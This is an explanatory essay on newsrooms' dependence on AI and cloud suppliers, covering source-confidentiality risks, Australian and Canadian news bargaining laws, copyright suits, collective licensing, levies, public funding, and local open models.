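Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells a reporter about a dangerous unreleased model. The reporter records the interview and uploads the recording to ChatGPT for a transcript. OpenAI's servers now hold the engineer's voice, which her colleagues might recognise, and details that only a few employees know.

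How an AI company may handle a recording that a reporter uploads depends partly on the type of account. Terms that OpenAI published in 2025 allowed it to train models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. It did not train on business customers' data by default, and some of those customers could arrange for it to store nothing after processing a request. For both types of account, authorised staff or contractors could see some material for limited purposes, such as investigating abuse or complying with the law.

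AI companies can change their terms on data use, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it began training on the conversations of consumers who did not opt out. Terms also differ between cloud services. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Amazon's terms in December 2023 let it use recordings from its transcription service to improve its products by default, and opting out was not straightforward.

A court can override the customer's choices. American prosecutors can generally obtain stored files from a supplier with a search warrant, and a judge can forbid the supplier to tell the customer. In January 2021 the Justice Department secretly obtained a court order requiring Google, which ran the New York Times's email, to hand over the email logs of four of the newspaper's reporters. Google wanted to notify the newspaper, as its contract required. The contract helped by giving Google a reason to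 resist, and the department eventually dropped the demand without getting the logs.

Private lawsuits are harder to predict. Federal law generally prevents a communications provider from giving a customer's messages to someone suing another person, though courts have not settled how this applies to every AI service. The supplier may also be a party to the case. In May 2025 a judge in the newspapers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would normally have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not cover Enterprise customers. The publishers later sought 20 million conversations, from which OpenAI was first to remove identifying details. This would not fully protect the engineer if the interview described a meeting of only four people.

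The engineer's employer can search its own servers without a court order. But searching a newspaper's business account to find a leaker would probably breach its contract, and it could lose many customers if they found out. No AI company is publicly known to have done this with a journalist's transcript.

Other technology companies have used customers' data to look for leakers, though. In 2012 Microsoft read the Hotmail messages of a blogger who had received leaked Windows code, and identified the employee responsible. Its terms allowed the search, but after the case became public in 2014, Microsoft promised to refer such cases to the police. In December 2022 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had obtained journalists' TikTok data to try to find out who was leaking to them. Both cases are good reasons for news organisations not to rely on a supplier choosing not to search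 their data.

For reporting on AI companies, the risk of exposing a source seems more urgent than the loss of control that worries van Drunen. An editor can correct a poor summary before publication, but a source whose employer identifies her may lose her job, and her colleagues may stop talking to reporters.

Many newsrooms seem unprepared for the privacy risks of outside AI tools. CNTI (2026), a report from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, found that few newsroom policies clearly state when journalists should avoid such tools. In a Reuters Institute survey, 43% of British journalists said their outlet had rules on data privacy and security in AI. Reporters may not know which companies handle an interview recording, because a small transcription firm may rent its model from OpenAI and its servers from Amazon. Reporters can avoid this problem by transcribing by hand or using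 a program that runs entirely on their own computer.

### How easily a newsroom can leave

Many publishers reply that suppliers compete. One executive told Simon that if Amazon's text-to-speech voice no longer suited their company, they would use Google's, and then Microsoft's. A British data manager said that AI had become cheaper and more widely available, and that they did not mind using one company's technology as long as the price was right and competition worked. By this account, newsrooms depend on AI companies much as they depend on a telephone company.

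A news outlet with several AI suppliers can use another company's model when it investigates one of them. This reduces the risk of bias and keeps the material off the servers of the company under investigation. The approach suits simple tasks such as transcription, and Forbes already gets its internal AI tools from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*. However, the same reporter may next investigate the company whose model they used.

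Moving a whole publishing system is much harder. A German IT manager told Simon that it was "not like moving a box from A to B". The newsroom has to transfer its archive, reconnect its other software and retrain its staff while it keeps publishing. It also has few large cloud companies to choose from. Competition between them does little to improve confidentiality if their standard contracts offer similar protection.

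Large publishers have more ways to protect themselves. AlgoSoc notes that some use several clouds or keep journalistic data on local servers. Such publishers can also pay lawyers to negotiate notice of legal demands, and hire people who understand the technology. In *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, Mayhew (2026) reports that 61% of respondents to a survey of newsrooms in 86 countries blamed slow adoption on a lack of technical skills or AI expertise. The article was partner content for FT Strategies, a consultancy that helped run the survey and advises publishers, but the finding is consistent with what Simon heard in his interviews.

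A small outlet usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms. If it cannot afford business accounts, its reporters may use personal ones, which often give their sources less protection.

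## Proposals to make the press less dependent

News organisations depend on large technology companies for some of their income, many of their readers and most of their AI tools. Governments, publishers and donors have proposed ways to reduce this dependence and tried several. Few were designed with AI companies in mind, and most make the press dependent on someone else, often the state.

### Australia's bargaining laws

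A bargaining law makes platform companies negotiate payments to news publishers. Australia passed the first major one in February 2021. Under its News Media Bargaining Code, the treasurer could designate a platform, which then had to negotiate with registered publishers. If they failed to agree, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Before the treasurer designated any platform, Google and Meta signed deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year.

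Australia's News Media Bargaining Code only applied to platforms that carried news, so a platform could avoid it by removing news. Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia for several days while Parliament was debating the bill, and in 2024 it announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers.

Parliament passed a successor, the News Bargaining Incentive, on August 20, 2026. It covers social media and search companies with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue, and charges them 2.75% of that revenue. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reports that these four companies are in scope and owe the charge whether or not they carry news.

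A platform can cancel the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses, though deals with any one publisher can offset at most a quarter of it. JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) explains that payments to large publishers count at 150% of their value and payments to small and medium-sized ones at 200%. A platform that owes A$60 million could therefore cancel the charge with A$40 million in deals with large publishers.

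ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news* reports the government's estimate that publishers would receive A$200 million to A$250 million a year if the platforms made deals, and A$350 million to A$400 million if they paid the charge. The government prefers deals, and so does Country Press Australia, which represents about 240 local and regional newspapers.

The charge would probably be better for journalists who investigate these companies. A newspaper with a Google deal has to worry about renewing it, whereas the government will distribute the money from the charge mainly by formula. Julie Eisenberg, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026), explains that 10% goes to the national news agency and to grants for very small publishers. Registered news businesses share the rest according to how many editorial workers they employ, so Google could not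 reduce a newspaper's share because it disliked an article.

The state gains influence instead. The law defines which editorial jobs count and excludes presenters and opinion writers, and ministers can change some of the weightings by regulation. Recipients must also maintain their staff numbers the following year.

The technology industry's main objection is that the law takes money from mostly American companies to benefit Australian ones. CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) argues that the law breaches the two countries' trade agreement and has no meaningful connection to whether a platform benefits from news. CCIA is a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. The connection is weak, but the government weakened it on purpose because Meta had shown that a platform could avoid the old code by dropping news. The charge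 is easier to defend as a tax on digital advertising that pays for a public good than as payment for articles.

Eisenberg's criticism is harder to answer. The platforms still decide whether to make deals and with whom, so they can favor some publishers over others. Big publishers have influence too. In early August the government planned to lower the limit on each publisher's share of the offset from 25% to about 17%. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that Nine and News Corp objected and that the government restored the 25% limit. Both companies own newspapers that were covering the bill.

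The law also leaves out search services that rely solely or mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It covers Google's search engine, even though that shows AI summaries, but not ChatGPT. If Australians move from search engines to chatbots, the charge could raise less money just as publishers lose more readers.

### Canada's Online News Act

A law that makes platforms pay for news can lead them to drop it instead, as Meta did in Canada. Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023, and that August Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November it agreed to pay the news industry C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from bargaining with publishers. The government had estimated that the law would bring in about C$172 million from Google and C$62 million from Meta, so publishers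 got less than half the expected total.

A year after Meta's block began, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. The group estimated that Canadians were seeing news about 11 million fewer times a day on the two services. About 30% of local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting, and only 22% of Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news.

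People still discussed politics on Facebook, sometimes by posting screenshots of articles. A screenshot can spread a story, but it brings the newspaper no visitors, and readers cannot easily check that it is genuine. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found in an analysis for Reuters that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the block to 6.9% in the 90 days after. The share would have risen even if unreliable sites had gained nothing, because engagement with reliable ones had collapsed. These studies measured what people saw and shared, so they cannot show how much less Canadians knew.

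Australia's new law would charge Meta even if it removed every news story, so supporters of bargaining laws can argue that Australia has closed the loophole. But the law does not stop Meta from removing news, and a company that has to pay either way may decide that carrying news isn't worth the trouble.

Meta used to argue that it did not need news. AI companies would find that harder to argue. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), based on 34 interviews with people in the news and technology industries, points out that they need reliable text to train their models and current reporting to answer questions. By the centre's account, they argue instead that they do not need to ask permission to use journalism or pay for it. Their need for it gives publishers some bargaining power if the courts rule that AI companies must get permission.

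### Copyright suits and collective licensing

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, argued for fighting in court at a conference in Marseille on June 1, 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times chief*, reports that he accused AI companies of "brazen theft" and of using journalists' work to build replacement products. He said private investment in AI in the United States had reached $350 billion in 2025, and that less than half of 1% of it appeared to go to the people and companies whose work supplied the data.

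Sulzberger urged publishers to enforce their rights, accept only deals close to fair value, lobby legislators and work with other creative industries. He wants laws requiring crawlers to identify themselves and AI companies to disclose when and how they use news. The public would also learn something about training data from these disclosures.

He has an interest in this, because the Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and Amazon pays it for a licence. The Times has spent more than $20 million on its AI lawsuits, about as much as Amazon pays it in a year. Few newspapers could afford that, though many would benefit if the Times won.

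Even a clear copyright victory for publishers would have limits, because copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. If a newspaper spends six months proving that a company hid an accident, a chatbot may be able to report the discovery in different words without infringing copyright. A ruling might therefore be worth more to the owner of a large archive than to a small outlet that breaks important stories.

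In collective licensing, one organisation sells a licence to all its members' work and divides the income among them. This is meant to help publishers that cannot sue or negotiate alone. Courtney Radsch, who studies journalism and technology policy, has argued that publishers need to work together to calculate what journalism is worth to AI systems. Most deals are secret, so a publisher negotiating alone has little idea what others received.

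Denmark has gone furthest, with nearly its whole news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiating through one organisation, DPCMO. According to the Reuters Institute, DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines to license the text shown in results. It has no deal with OpenAI, which it sued in February 2026. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google do not dispute that they trained on Danish articles but will not pay. Danish publishers have stayed united so far, and as a result have gone without the individual deals that OpenAI signed in other European countries.

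The RSL Collective is trying something similar worldwide. Its members use a file on their websites to tell crawlers the terms for using their content, and AI companies would pay a single price to license all of it. The collective had about 1,500 media members in spring 2026, including The Guardian and the Associated Press, but its licence was not yet active. SPUR, a British-led coalition that includes the BBC and the Financial Times, is developing shared standards, but its members make their own deals.

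Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* raises the objection that licensing costs could shut small AI developers out of the market, though it also describes RSL's single point of contact as a practical way to pay publishers. A single licence would be cheaper to arrange than hundreds of contracts, but whether a start-up could afford it depends on the price. A high price would hurt OpenAI much less than its smaller competitors.

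### What a levy could pay for

A levy taxes platforms or AI companies to fund journalism, so no one has to agree on what an article is worth. UTS's Centre for Media Transition argued for a simple levy in Australia before the government chose a mixture of tax and bargaining. A California bill to tax large platforms' advertising would have raised about $500 million a year for newsrooms, but lawmakers dropped it in 2024 when the state and Google agreed on a much smaller fund.

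The table compares the cost of a specialist team with what Australia's charge would raise from an AI company earning A$250 million there, if the charge were extended to AI companies. The rate comes from the law, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI company's Australian revenue | A$250,000,000 |
| Levy at 2.75% | A$6,875,000 |
| Four reporters at A$130,000 each | A$520,000 |
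| Editor | A$180,000 |
| Data specialist | A$150,000 |
| Legal review and insurance | A$120,000 |
| Travel, secure equipment and software | A$80,000 |
| Yearly cost of the team | A$1,050,000 |
| Teams the levy could pay for | About 6.5 |

Six specialist teams would greatly improve AI reporting in a country the size of Australia, but the current formula would spread the money across every registered newsroom. If 10,000 editorial workers qualified, 90% of this levy would come to about A$619 each, or less than A$4,000 for a team of six journalists.

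The whole scheme would make a bigger difference. If the platforms paid A$375 million, the middle of the government's estimate, the same calculation would give A$33,750 per worker and A$202,500 for the team, about a fifth of its cost. This would help an editor who already wanted an AI team, but it would not create one. Ministers could reserve some of the money for AI reporting, but that would let politicians choose what reporters cover.

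A levy also gives publishers a financial interest in the companies' growth, since the fund rises with their revenue. This conflict of interest is weaker than the one a licensing deal creates, because no single article affects the payment. The bigger danger is probably political, since publishers that hired reporters with levy money could lose that money in a trade negotiation. The White House called an early draft of Australia's law "foreign extortion", according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). In 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax under pressure from President Trump.

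### Public and pooled funds

Governments can also pay for journalism from general taxes or a licence fee, usually with an independent body between the politicians and the newsroom to limit political influence. In Britain, the BBC uses licence-fee money to pay for about 165 reporters who work for local news organisations and cover councils and other public bodies. Many outlets can publish their stories. The same arrangement could pay for reporters to cover AI companies, and their stories would be available to small outlets that cannot afford a specialist.

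An intermediary cannot stop the government from cutting its budget. The United States created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to keep federal money for public radio and television at a distance from politicians. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused NPR and PBS of bias, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation, which then closed. California made a smaller cut when it reduced its first payment to its fund with Google from $30 million to $10 million.

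Supporters of public funding can point out that many democracies, including Norway, have subsidised newspapers for decades and still have newspapers that criticise the government. A multi-year budget and a published formula for dividing it make it harder to punish a single outlet, though a hostile legislature can still abolish the whole scheme.

Private donors can set up a pooled fund that chooses which newsrooms to support, so a newsroom owes less to any one donor. Press Forward, an American coalition of foundations, started in 2023 with pledges of more than $500 million for local news over five years. In 2024 its pooled fund gave 205 small newsrooms $100,000 each.

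Pooling donations does little to make the press less dependent if most of the money comes from one source, as the Tarbell Center's does. A fund for AI reporting would be more credible if it capped each donor's share and let people with no ties to AI companies or AI safety groups choose the recipients, though it might take longer to raise.

AI companies could contribute to such a fund, but the technology industry's record of funding journalism is a reason for caution. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) observes that technology companies often concentrated their journalism programmes in regions where they faced the most pressure from regulators. A company that gave because of such pressure would have little incentive to continue once it eased.

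### Tools that newsrooms control

Even with more money, a newsroom could still store confidential interviews on a technology company's servers. The Journalism Cloud Alliance wants newsrooms to share cheaper, safer technical infrastructure and to bargain with cloud companies as a group. The Global Forum for Media Development and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an investigative network, started the alliance in 2024.

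Development and Cooperation's *Independent journalism in the age of Big Tech and AI* identifies two problems. The first is that data protection and press laws differ between countries, so one system may not suit every newsroom. The second is that the alliance began with donations and needs a lasting source of income, but many of the small outlets that would benefit most cannot afford another fee. A shared system would also need excellent security, since someone who broke into it might reach the files of many investigative teams.

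In December 2026, Grut, who works for the Fritt Ord Foundation in Norway, made a simpler proposal, that newsrooms run open models on their own computers. He writes that these models are only months behind the best commercial ones, and that some small enough to run on a laptop can already transcribe interviews, summarise text and search documents without sending anything to the cloud.

The local newspaper iTromsø, in northern Norway, already does this. Its assistant for analysis and investigations, NicolAI, runs entirely on a computer inside the newsroom and won an innovation award from the Norwegian Online News Association. Some small newsrooms may be unable to copy it, because they would need someone to install, update and repair the system. Grut suggests that journalists address this by developing such tools together and competing on stories.

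Local models protect sources better than any other proposal here, because recordings never leave the newsroom. The supplier also can't withdraw a downloaded model or raise its price.

However, the newsroom still depends on other companies to build new models, and developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop releasing open ones. A local copy also keeps any bias from its training, such as the slight favouritism towards DeepSeek that Finke and Casper found in the company's models.

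Public institutions could supply newsrooms with models too. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. The National Library of Norway has published NB-Whisper, a speech recognition model that journalists can use to transcribe Norwegian interviews. The library built it on a model that OpenAI had released, so public alternatives can still rely on a company's work. These institutions have much less money than the frontier companies, but newsrooms rarely need the most capable model to transcribe an interview.

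### What European law covers

European law already regulates media freedom, platforms and AI. Van Drunen examined whether it helps newsrooms understand their AI tools, build their own or switch suppliers.

The European Media Freedom Act and the Digital Markets Act give publishers some information about how platforms measure audiences and advertising, but not about how a document-search tool selects what to highlight. Most newsroom tools also fall outside the AI Act's strictest categories. The AI Act requires AI companies to disclose general information about models, but van Drunen doubts that this is specific enough for an editor to judge a tool's effect on accuracy or diversity.

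The Digital Markets Act is poorly suited to helping newsrooms switch cloud providers because its threshold is 45 million monthly users, and cloud companies sell mainly to businesses. The European Commission had not designated any cloud service under the Act when van Drunen wrote, though in November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's. The Data Act is more useful because it requires cloud providers to help customers move their data and to remove switching charges. Researchers know little about how much this helps newsrooms.

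None of these laws clearly stops a supplier from punishing a critical newspaper. Van Drunen suggests adapting a German rule that forbids platforms from discriminating between pieces of journalistic content without an objective reason. Under a similar rule for cloud services, Amazon could not raise the price only for a newspaper that had investigated it. It could still raise the price for everyone, so van Drunen also wants collective bargaining and stronger rights to switch suppliers.

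European programmes to help newsrooms build their own tools focus on sharing data and reaching larger audiences. Van Drunen argues that newsrooms also need money and technical experts, and warns that subsidising tools that need a lot of computing power could make newsrooms more reliant on the companies that rent it out.

Van Drunen is wary of special laws for the press, because officials would have to decide which organisations count as media and could abuse that power. General rules on AI and cloud services avoid this problem and also protect bloggers and campaign groups. Australia's payment scheme, which relies on registered publishers and eligible jobs, carries that risk. Van Drunen discloses having written a chapter for a book project that received funding from Microsoft, one of the suppliers discussed in the article.

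The table compares the proposals by the weak point they address and the new dependence they create.

| Proposal | Weak point | Tried? | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining law | Income | Australia since 2021, Canada since 2023 | On platforms' choice of partners and on governments |
| Copyright suits | Income; control of articles | Yes, many undecided | On courts and a few rich plaintiffs |
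| Collective licensing | Income; terms of distribution | Denmark, without an OpenAI deal; RSL's licence not active by spring 2026 | On the collective and on AI companies' payments |
| Levy shared by formula | Income; editorial control | Australia, as the alternative to deals | On the state, trade policy and platforms' revenue |
| Public fund | Income; editorial control | Yes, in many countries | On legislatures |
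| Pooled donations | Income; editorial control | Yes, for local news | On foundations and whoever chooses recipients |
| Shared cloud | Tools; source protection | Journalism Cloud Alliance, at an early stage | On the shared operator and its donors |
| Open models on newsroom computers | Tools; source protection | iTromsø and others | On model developers and technical staff |
| Publicly built models | Tools | Switzerland and Norway | On public budgets |
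| Rules on transparency, switching and discrimination | Tools; editorial control | Partly, in the EU | On regulators |
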